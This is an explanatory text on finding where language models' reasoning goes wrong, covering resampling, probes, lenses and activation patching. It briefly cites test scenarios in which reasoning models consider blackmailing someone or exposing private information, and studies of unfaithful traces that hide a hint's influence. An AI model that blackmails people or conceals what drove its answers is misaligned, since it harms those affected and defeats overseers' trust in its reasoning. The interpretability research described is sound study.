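Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.42 between humans and 0.26 with the judge, which implies a chance agreement of about 78% in both cases. Observed agreement therefore exceeded chance by about nine percentage points between humans and about six with the judge, out of a possible 22. There is no such figure for GSM8K, where the judge had no program to support it.

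### Why the first wrong step is the one to keep

Most of these disagreements, both among the humans and with the judge, were about steps that came after an earlier mistake. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to evaluate this expression:

`not ((False or (True and False)) or (True or False))`

The model correctly works out that the part before the middle "or" is False. But when it copies out the expression in its second step, it drops a pair of brackets:

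`not (False or (True and False)) or (True or False)`

The "not" now applies only to the first half. The model then reduces the expression to "not False or True", evaluates "not False" as True, and evaluates "True or True" as True. The last two steps are valid for the rewritten expression, but the model should have reached "not (False or True)", so the correct answer to the original problem is False.

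The step "not False = True" is correct if one judges it by what came just before it, but not if it is supposed to help solve the original problem. Two careful people could therefore label it differently without either making a mistake.

The team cut off each trace after its first wrong step, which avoids the question and also makes sense for debugging. Once the brackets are gone, the model is solving a different problem, and its activations at "not False" would show a normal computation on bad input. Cutting the traces should also remove most of the kappa problem, though the team doesn't report a kappa for the shortened traces.

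### Long traces that backtrack

The rule works well for short traces, where the model rarely backtracks. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering, backtrack often, so the first wrong step may be harmless because the model later abandoned it. The developer needs to find the first wrong step that the final answer still depends on.

Language models can't easily identify the first wrong step. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes giving a strong model each full trace with the correct solution and asking it to name the errors. This failed on traces of more than 10,000 tokens, often because the judge attributed the error to a branch that the reasoning model had already abandoned.

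A person can work backwards from the answer instead. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a visual tool for this. One study participant used it on a faulty trace of 97 steps. She clicked on the answer, and the tool highlighted the chain of steps behind it. The model was calculating digit by digit and kept getting impossible values, such as a digit of 10. Each time, it adjusted the earlier digits, but the cause was a borrowing mistake earlier in the trace.

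Li, Wang and colleagues automate part of this for Qwen3-8B on three kinds of puzzle. A model translates each step of a reasoning trace into an operation, such as deriving a result or assuming a hypothesis. A program then builds a tree of everything the trace has established so far and checks each new step against it. In one logic puzzle, Qwen3-8B made an assumption at step 66 and contradicted it at step 90. A process reward model missed the contradiction and flagged step 112, where Qwen3-8B correctly retracted the assumption.

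Human annotators confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that the tree method flagged, but only 9% of those that the process reward model flagged. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the process reward model was trained on mathematics rather than puzzles, and the tree method can use the puzzle's rules and solution. Still, someone debugging a model on a task with known rules can reasonably use that advantage. Such rules would be much harder to write for legal or medical reasoning.

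Dividing a trace into steps takes thought. Zhao and colleagues split theirs with regular expressions, which works when the model numbers its steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) points out that the sentences of an ordinary trace don't reliably line up with logical steps. Its method is to prompt the model to write one thought at a time, with a marker after each. If thought $j$ contains the error, the software keeps everything before it and has the model continue from there. The new format changes the prompt, so a developer using it for debugging has to check that the original failure still occurs.

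### Resampling from each sentence

Whether a step decides the answer is a separate question from whether it is wrong. To find the deciding steps, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) cuts a trace before each sentence and has the model finish it many times.

They used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. (Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the solve rate, but that is enough for picking problems.) For each chosen problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

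For every sentence $S_i$, the model wrote 100 continuations with the sentence in place, and 100 from the point just before it. In the second set, the model writes some other sentence $T_i$, which may simply be $S_i$ in different words. The team therefore kept only the continuations in which $T_i$ meant something different, as measured by a separate model that compares sentences. The importance of the sentence is then:

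$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the final answer with the sentence in place, and $A'$ is the final answer without it. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. A sentence scores near zero if swapping it for a different one would not affect the answers.

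In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes three bits, while each of the other four digits takes four. The model instead counts four bits for all five digits, which makes 20. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations that reach 19 steadily falls. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal (419,430) and then to binary, and the share rises sharply.

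An older method interrupts the trace and forces the model to answer on the spot. It misses sentence 13, because at that point the model has made a plan but hasn't calculated anything. Across all 20 traces, the forced-answer method rated sentences with calculations as most important, while resampling gave more importance to sentences where the model makes a plan or expresses doubt. This suggests that the cause of a wrong calculation will sometimes be an earlier sentence that contains no calculation. The evidence comes from only 20 traces of one model, and Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary.

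The method takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average trace needs about 14,400, because the continuations from before one sentence can also serve as those with the previous sentence in place. Generating the two sets separately would double that number. A developer who only wants to know where a trace went wrong can use fewer. In the study of Qwen3 models, the software divides each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens, tests every second step with 8 continuations, and then tests some of them with 16.

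That study also gives a precise definition of the point where a trace becomes hopeless. If $V_t$ is the chance of a correct answer when the model continues from step $t$, the best value still to come is:

$$V_t^{*} = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The failing step is the first one at which $V_t^{*}$ is 0.1 or less. The chance of success goes up and down, as it did in the base-16 problem, and taking the maximum over later steps avoids counting a brief dip from which the model recovers.

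With so few continuations, the labels are noisy. A model that succeeds 30% of the time from a given step will still fail all eight continuations about once in 17 tries. The definition helps somewhat, because all the continuations from every later step must fail too, but a label near the boundary could easily be off by a step or two.

In more than half of the wrong traces, the chance of success was already at or below 0.1 before the model had written anything. Resampling can't find a deciding step in these cases. It is therefore worth sampling the whole problem first, and resampling within a trace only if the model sometimes gets the answer right.

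When a deciding step did exist, it usually came late in the trace. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It reports that errors in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B often appear early, on problems from the AMC and AIME mathematics competitions. The two studies used different models and problems, and they also located different things. In the 1.5B study, another language model, with human checks, marked the segments that introduced a fatal error. The Qwen3 study measured when the model stopped being able to recover. A model can make a mistake early and still have a fair chance of recovering from it a thousand tokens later. The early mistake is therefore the better place to look for the cause of a failure, while the later step is more useful for investigating why the model didn't recover.

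### Testing a suspected sentence

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found problems with testing a suspicious sentence by deleting it or by writing in a better one. Models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later, so a single deletion can make an important sentence look unimportant. They therefore resample until the idea stays out of the whole trace, and only then compare the answers.

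A different problem with handwritten sentences is that the model tends to ignore them. The team tested this on four reasoning models, in scenarios where the model considers blackmailing someone or exposing private information. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the surrounding text 24.5% of the time. When the team sampled from the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, that rate fell to 11.4%, and the sampled sentences also had a much larger effect on the final decision.

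These were decisions rather than calculations, and a model may respond differently to a corrected sum. But sampling is no harder than writing the sentence by hand. In the arithmetic example, the developer would sample the second step until it began with "Add", then count how often the model reached 147.

### When the text doesn't show where the error arose

All of this assumes that the error arises in the written trace. Researchers call a trace unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and there is good evidence that some traces are unfaithful.

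Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen 14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked a trace in which the model gave the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

They then pasted the first sentence of the trace under the same question, with the hint removed, and had the model finish the trace 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. It would have jumped at one sentence if that sentence alone had caused the failure. Instead, the hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across the traces, the word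 "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

When a hint in the prompt has biased a model's reasoning, a reader might find a first wrong step in the trace, but that step wouldn't be the cause. Resampling from each sentence with the hint still in the prompt wouldn't reveal the cause either, because the hint would still influence every continuation. Each sentence might look reasonable, with the bias affecting only which sentences the model wrote.

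The trace is still useful in these cases. The pasted text carried much of the hint's influence even after the hint was removed, so the model was to some extent reasoning its way to the wrong answer, not just inventing a justification for it. But the developer has to look at the prompt as well as the trace. The experiment suggests removing a suspicious part of the prompt, keeping the trace up to the error, and comparing how often the model goes wrong with and without that part. If the failure rate barely changes, the influence is already in the trace. If it drops a lot, the model was still using that part of the prompt when it made the mistake, whether or not it mentioned it.

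## Reading from the activations whether the model had the right answer

At the start of step two in 7\*((5+9)+7), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote "Multiply" although one addition remained inside the brackets. A developer who reads the activations at that point wants to know whether the information about the brackets was absent, present but unused by the layers that determined the verb, or present but outweighed by a stronger signal for "Multiply".

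| The information was | Typical evidence | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The model also fails a question about that information alone | Supply it through the prompt, a tool or further training |
| Present but unused | The information is readable in the activations, but changing it doesn't change the answer | Get it to where the model needs it, for example by having the model write it down first |
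| Present but outweighed | The right and wrong answers are both readable, and the wrong one scores higher | Weaken the wrong signal or strengthen the right one |

The written trace is a poor guide to whether the model had the right answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes inserting errors into the traces of R1 models on GSM8K. In 55% to 78% of cases, the models gave the right final answer without correcting the error in the trace. They may have memorised some answers or solved the problem again from scratch. Conversely, *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites work on factual questions in which a model's activations ranked the right answer highest, yet the model consistently failed to produce it.

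### Cheap checks first

A developer can often rule out a missing fact as the cause of a wrong answer by asking the model for that fact on its own. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions that chain two to four facts. Llama 3 8B got 2,214 of them wrong, but in 1,294 of those cases (58%) it gave every fact correctly when asked about each one separately. For GPT-J-6B, an older and weaker model, the share was 34%, so its failures more often involved a missing fact. A correct answer to a separate question shows that the model can produce the fact, but the model may still not have retrieved it while working on the longer question.

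Token entropy takes almost no compute, because the model has already calculated the probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If "Add" and "Multiply" each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.47 bits. High entropy at the word that decides the step would be consistent with two competing signals of similar strength. But entropy is also high where the model could phrase the same thing in several ways, and low where the model assigns most of the probability to a wrong token.

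*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a related signal, the log-probability of the whole trace, on 200 maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B. The signal's AUROC was 0.68. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed reached 0.82 but took five times the compute. If entropy performs similarly to log-probability, it is more useful for choosing which positions to examine than for judging a whole trace.

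### The logit lens

The logit lens shows which token the model would favour if its computation stopped after a given layer. It takes the residual stream $\mathbf{h}^{\ell}$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the final normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$, which the model itself uses only after the last layer:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h}^{\ell})\big)$$

Here is an invented reading for the verb in step two. After layer 10, neither verb ranks high. After layer 18, the logit for "Add" is 1 higher than the logit for "Multiply", so "Add" has 73% of the probability that the two words share. After layer 26, the logit for "Add" is 2 lower, and "Multiply" has 88%. The developer would suspect that the model first favoured "Add", the right word, and that something between layers 18 and 26 outweighed it. The developer would then test the heads and MLP layers in that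 range.

The lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. This is roughly true of late layers but not of early ones, where the readings are often meaningless even if the information is there. The lens also reads single tokens, which makes it awkward to use for names and long numbers that span several. A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. Anthropic's researchers found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer, so it doesn't help find the intermediate steps.

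Their own alternative is the Jacobian lens, which they introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream at position $t$ would affect the last layer at that position and every later one, $t'$, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

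Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ before applying the output matrix approximately converts the activation to the last layer's coordinates. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

In one of the paper's examples, which is very close to the arithmetic problem above, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 without writing any steps. Around 71% of the way through the network, the intermediate values separated in the order of the calculation. The top reading was 21, then 42 about 8 percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the final layers. In a failing run, a developer could look for the first of these values that is wrong or missing.

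The researchers also tested whether the model used such intermediate values. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal, and "spider" appears in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

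However, a blank reading doesn't prove that information is absent. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, although no character count appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers did appear there. A clear reading also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. "Spanish" appeared while the model continued a Spanish passage, but swapping it for "French" didn't change the language the model wrote in.

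These results come from Anthropic's models, but anyone with a model's weights can compute the lens. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### The two-hop case

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of an intermediate answer that the model fails to use. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon (the bridge entity) and from him to Yoko Ono, without writing anything in between. The team studied six Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, and picked failures in which the model could answer both halves separately, so the facts weren't missing from the weights.

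They read out the bridge entity with a method called Patchscopes. They recorded the activation at the last token of "Imagine" and used it to replace the activation at the final "x" of another prompt, which lists names with short descriptions. If the model then described John Lennon, the activation must have represented him in some form. Patchscopes works in early layers, where the logit lens doesn't, and it can produce whole names.

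In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was readable at that position in 46% of cases, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. On average, it first appeared at layer 8.9 when the model was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. The last word of the prompt began to receive the information it drew on at layer 10.2 when the model was right and at layer 7.5 when it was wrong. In the failures, the transfer therefore seems to have started before the bridge entity appeared. By the time the bridge entity arrived, the model was in its later layers, which may not store the fact about Lennon's wife.

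The timing evidence is less consistent in the other models. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

Biran and colleagues therefore tested the idea with an intervention called back-patching. They recorded an activation at a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at an earlier layer in the same position. This sent the half-finished result through some of the same layers a second time. In Llama 3 8B, back-patching repaired 47% of the failures when they patched the last position and 39% when they patched the end of the first hop. Across all six models, the repair rate ranged from 32% to 66%.

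These figures are an upper limit on what back-patching could do in practice, because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and a developer wouldn't know which to use without knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues say that prompting the model to write out its steps would work far better. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, every layer can use it in the next pass.

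Later work suggests that the failures have more than one cause. *CaKE* (2025), which studies Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, reports that when the bridge entity hadn't reached the last position, copying it forward from the end of the first hop usually helped more. When the bridge entity had reached that position but was too weak to trigger the second hop, back-patching helped more.

In *Back Attention* (2025), the bridge entity outscores the correct answer, so the model would reply "John Lennon". The paper also reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Li and colleagues find right and wrong signals competing within the same attention heads. *Back Attention* is named after its remedy, which lets lower layers attend to higher ones. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) lists this remedy among the methods that improve multi-hop answers.

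Models may also not resolve longer chains one hop at a time. Liu and colleagues' results on two-hop questions were consistent with that order. On four-hop questions, though, the final answer was readable at the last token of the prompt in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject's position only at layer 5.6. They think the early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers pick one out. If so, finding the final answer in an earlier layer than the intermediate one doesn't necessarily mean the reading is wrong.

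### Training a probe

A lens can only look for words. If the developer wants to find something without an obvious word, such as whether a step is correct, they can train a probe:

1. Decide what to predict. The usual label is whether the final answer is right, but the needed information can be a more useful target. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses a "fact probe" at the position of an entity in the question and an "answer probe" at the question's last token. If the fact is readable and the answer isn't, the model has probably retrieved the fact but not finished the computation.
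2. Choose some candidate layers and a position of the same kind in every example.
3. Record the activations $\mathbf{h}$ and fit a simple classifier, usually $p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, while the language model stays fixed.
4. Hold out whole problems. Activations from one trace are so similar that a random split would put near-copies of the test examples into the training data. The choice of layer also has to be made without the test problems.
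5. Train the same probe on a control task, for instance predicting a random label attached to each word. If it does nearly as well there, it is flexible enough to memorise, and a high score on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

A linear probe trained on only 100 traces, with 4,096 numbers per activation, can usually fit any labels, so its accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the activations encode those labels.

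A control with random labels can't detect when the real labels correlate with something trivial. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy and easily passed a test against shuffled labels. But the three kinds of problem also came in different formats, which explained the whole result. The developer should therefore match the format of the examples and check how well a classifier can predict the labels from the text alone.

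In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six reasoning models: QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and one of logic puzzles (KnowLogic). They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each chunk contained one intermediate answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the answers right or wrong. The probe took as input the last layer's activations at the end of each chunk.

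For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Larger models generally did better, with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B above 0.9 on AIME. The probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, differing from the actual share of correct answers by 10 percentage points or less in most combinations of model and dataset, and by 14 in the worst. A probe trained on MATH worked just as well on GSM8K (0.83), but one trained on GSM8K was close to guessing on KnowLogic's logic puzzles (0.56).

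Using the probe to stop the model once an answer looked right saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. The models had been continuing to reason after reaching an answer that the probe, reading their activations, rated as probably correct. For debugging, the more interesting traces are those in which the model reaches an intermediate answer with a high score and then abandons it. The developer would look in those traces for what led the model to abandon the answer.

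Newer results vary a lot. Yuan and colleagues trained probes on 100 MATH problems for each of nine models and tested some of the probes on 200 other problems. The AUROC was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72 on the new problems, so cross-validation can greatly overstate how well a probe works on new problems. The near-chance probes of Zhao and colleagues were tested on single arithmetic steps by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than whole traces.

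### Why predicting an error doesn't explain it

A probe trained to detect errors can rely on any pattern that correlates with them. For example, hard problems produce more errors, so a probe that only detects hard problems can score well. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem. The wrong traces got higher error scores in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference was tiny in Qwen2.5-14B.

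Even if the probe reads real information about the error, later layers may not use it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) shows this in a three-layer transformer that does modular arithmetic in six internal steps without writing them out. A probe could read the intermediate result at all six. After corrupting an input, Liang and Pan copied in activations from a correct run, one step at a time. This restored about 80% of the answers when done at the first step and about 70% when done in the earlier layers at the second. Copying at later steps restored none, although the value was still clearly readable there.

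Yuan and colleagues tried to use their probes to correct errors. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and asking the model to try again whenever the probe flagged a trace didn't help. With 12 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, picking the trace with the best probe score gave 62% correct answers, against 75% for a simple majority vote. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

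This is good evidence that the probe's direction is a poor tool for repair, but it doesn't show that the error has no local cause. A probe's weights also cancel noise, so they needn't point along the difference between right and wrong traces. The team's patching test replaced activations with ones from a different trace, which could easily disrupt the text whatever the cause of the error. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the direction did raise accuracy, from 33% to 47%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 15 problems, so the model solved about two more than before.

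Patching an activation into a simpler run tests more directly what the activation contains. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) took activations from the traces of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K and copied them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. About 200 traces had ended in a wrong answer. For all but six of these, at least one copied activation led the model to the right answer.

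That result may overstate how often the model had the answer, because a typical trace allows nearly 3,000 attempts. Random vectors of the same length also worked in 20.7% of the cases where a real activation had. The patched run could also write out a new solution before answering. Activations from verbs succeeded 42% of the time and those from numbers in the calculations only 13%, which would make sense if many patches just prompted the model to start reasoning. In that case, some of the recovered answers would be new solutions rather than answers that the first trace contained and lost.

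In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) combined the successful and failed activations into one direction per question. Rotating a single activation onto this direction raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote a full trace. But sorting the activations requires knowing the right answer. When they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy fell back to 46%.

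### Following attention back through the trace

Sometimes the trace contains the needed information, but the model attends to the wrong part. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined where three distilled R1 models attend while writing the final answer. They found that some attention heads in the middle layers, which they call reasoning-focus heads, follow the trace closely from start to finish.

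They used one of these heads to debug a mistake by R1-Qwen-1.5B. The model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) to the form Ar² + Br + C. The right answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model left out the −24. Late in its trace, it had written "C is 0" without giving a reason. Averaged over all heads, the attention from these words went mostly to nearby tokens. But head 2 in layer 16 attended about five times as strongly as the average head to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. The team concludes that the model confused the vanished r³ term with the constant.

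This is plausible, but the error probably began earlier. Just before the remark about 0r³, the model had written the combined expression as 0r³ + 6r² − 4r, with no constant. "C is 0" is a correct reading of that expression, so the first wrong step was the one that lost the −24. The attention pattern explains at most why the model didn't correct the mistake later.

The team acknowledges that attention also doesn't prove that the model used what it attended to. They ran patching experiments on much simpler questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides. Changing the activation of one key word in the trace moved the model up to about halfway from one answer to the other. They didn't report the same test for "C is 0". A developer could run it by blocking that head's attention to the remark about 0r³ and checking whether the model still writes "C is 0".

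## Testing which components cause the error

The developer can use activation patching or knockouts to test whether the model uses the information that a probe or lens finds. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, while a knockout removes one component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. The developer then checks whether the output changes. They can repeat either test component by component and rank the components by their effect on the wrong word.

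### Activation patching step by step

Here is the procedure for the early "Multiply" in 7\*((5+9)+7):

1. Find a matching prompt with the same brackets but different digits, for which the model strongly favours "Add". Both prompts include the finished first step, and they have to line up token by token.
2. Choose a number that measures the error. A common choice is the logit of "Add" minus the logit of "Multiply".
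3. Run the good prompt, save the output of every component at every position, and note the logit difference.
4. Run the bad prompt and note its logit difference.
5. Run the bad prompt again with one replacement. When the run reaches the chosen component at the chosen position, a forward hook swaps in the saved output from the good run. The later layers then compute as usual from the changed input.
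6. Note the new logit difference, undo the replacement and go on to the next component.

The normalised recovery compares the effect of the patch with the whole gap between the two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{bad}}}{d_{\text{good}} - d_{\text{bad}}}$$

Here $d$ is the logit difference in each run. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) use a ratio of the same form in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*.

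In an invented example, the logit difference is 2.0 in the good run and −1.0 in the bad run, and copying one head's output from the good run into the bad run raises the difference to 1.4. The recovery is (1.4 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.8. "Add" has 27% of the two words' combined probability in the bad run, 80% after the patch and 88% in the good run.

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a negative value means it made the error worse. The model switches to "Add" as soon as the logit difference passes zero, which in this example takes a recovery of only 0.33. The ratio becomes unreliable when the two runs have similar logit differences. If these were 0.2 and −0.1, a trivial change of 0.1 would also count as a recovery of 0.33, so the developer needs prompts that produce large logit differences.

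Recoveries don't divide up the blame. If one head passes its signal to another, patching either of them may give a recovery of 0.8.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one at 30 positions takes 30,720 runs. Starting with patches to the whole residual stream at one layer and position is usually quicker, because each patch replaces everything the earlier layers have written there. Patching after the last layer, at the last position, always gives a recovery of 1, because the output depends on nothing else. So the developer can look for the earliest place where the recovery is high, then test the separate heads and MLP layers just before it.

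### Restoring and removing a component

Li and colleagues measure a knockout by the change in the model's output probabilities:

$$\text{effect}(t) = p(t \mid x) - p(t \mid x,\ \mathbf{a} = \mathbf{0})$$

The first term is the probability of token $t$ after the text $x$, and the second is the same probability with the head's output $\mathbf{a}$ set to zero. A large positive effect on "Multiply" means that the head made the wrong word much more likely, and a negative effect on "Add" means that it made the right word less likely.

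Dura and colleagues point out that restoring a good activation by patching can show that a head carries enough information to shift the answer, but it doesn't establish that the model needs the head. Removing the head is a separate test of whether the model needs it.

Suppose two heads both signal that a bracket is still open, and either signal is enough for the model to write "Add". Restoring one head repairs the bad run, but removing one from the good run changes nothing because the other still supplies the signal. If the model needs both signals, removing one head breaks the good run, but restoring one in the bad run doesn't help. A developer who runs only one of these tests could easily conclude that an important head is irrelevant.

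Knocking out a head by setting its output to zero can also mislead. The head may never output zero in normal use, so the later layers receive an input unlike anything in training, and the error might disappear because of this general disruption. Two simple precautions are to replace the head's output with its average over many prompts instead of zero, and to check that removing randomly chosen heads doesn't eliminate the error just as well.

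### The gradient shortcut and its errors

Attribution patching estimates the effects of thousands of patches without running them. The developer runs both prompts once and then makes one backward pass through the bad run. This computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference $M$ would change with each activation. The estimated effect of a patch is the gradient times the change that the patch would make:

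$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} M \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the component's activation in the bad run and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the difference between its good and bad activations. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to rank every component in the network.

The estimate is exact only if the effect is linear. For example, a later head might split its attention between the open bracket and the rest of the text, with 2% on the bracket in the bad run. Suppose a patch raises the bracket's attention score by 5. Attention follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at 2%, so the gradient predicts a rise to only 12%, while the real patch would raise it to 75%.

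*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how large such errors are in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the estimates differed from the results of real patches by an average of 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was about 20% when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name or a large enough number, and 53% when it had to recall a fact.

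Errors of this size can hide an important component. One head in GPT-2, an old, small model, ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A developer who followed up only the top 20 from attribution patching would have missed it.

Most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang therefore add a term for how the gradient itself changes along the path of the patch:

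$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top} H\, \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. One more backward pass gives the product $H\boldsymbol{\delta}$ without building the matrix. In the attention example, the correction raises the prediction from 12% to 35%, which is still far from 75%. Splitting the patch into several small steps and correcting each one gets closer.

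Five steps reduced the error on Llama 3.1 8B from 20% to 3.5% for names and to 6.5% for numbers, but only from 53% to 49% for facts. A single large correction can overshoot. In Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the name task from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered the error to 18%.

A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be inaccurate. When Zhang and Wang flagged every component in Pythia-410M whose ratio of correction to estimate was above 0.3, they caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much, so the ratio is better for choosing what to retest than for discarding estimates. The GPT-2 head had a ratio of 1.32.

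A developer can use attribution patching to rank the components, then run real patches on the top-ranked ones and any others the score flags. The tests used short completions and prompts that differed by a single word or name. Reasoning traces can differ much more, and larger differences make attribution patching's linear estimate less reliable.

### Errors that become more common in longer problems

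A model that solves a short problem often fails a longer one that requires the same skill. Li and colleagues studied this with seven tasks whose length they could control, including long multiplication, counting objects and simulating a short program. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

One task concerns a coin that starts heads up. The problem then lists up to 50 events, such as "Matthew doesn't flip" and "Ethan flips", and asks for the final state. The model works through them one at a time. Li and colleagues call each reasoning step a hop, and write the probability of a perfect response as a product:

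$$p(r_1, \dots, r_n, y \mid x) = p(r_1 \mid x)\; p(r_2 \mid x, r_1) \cdots p(y \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, each $r_i$ is one hop and $y$ is the final answer. A response fails if any factor fails, so the team examined the first wrong token.

Small error rates add up quickly in such a product. If each of 50 hops has a 1.5% chance of going wrong, the whole response is right only 47% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 46.2% of the 50-step coin problems right. (If only the final answer counts, guessing would get 50%.)

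The team sorted the mistakes in each task into five to nine types, and one or two types usually made up most of the mistakes. On the 50-step coin problems, 78.6% of the errors by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were wrongly recalled names. For example, the model might write that Alexander didn't flip the coin when it was Matthew's turn. In long multiplication, 96.3% of its errors came from taking the wrong digit or shifting a result by the wrong number of places.

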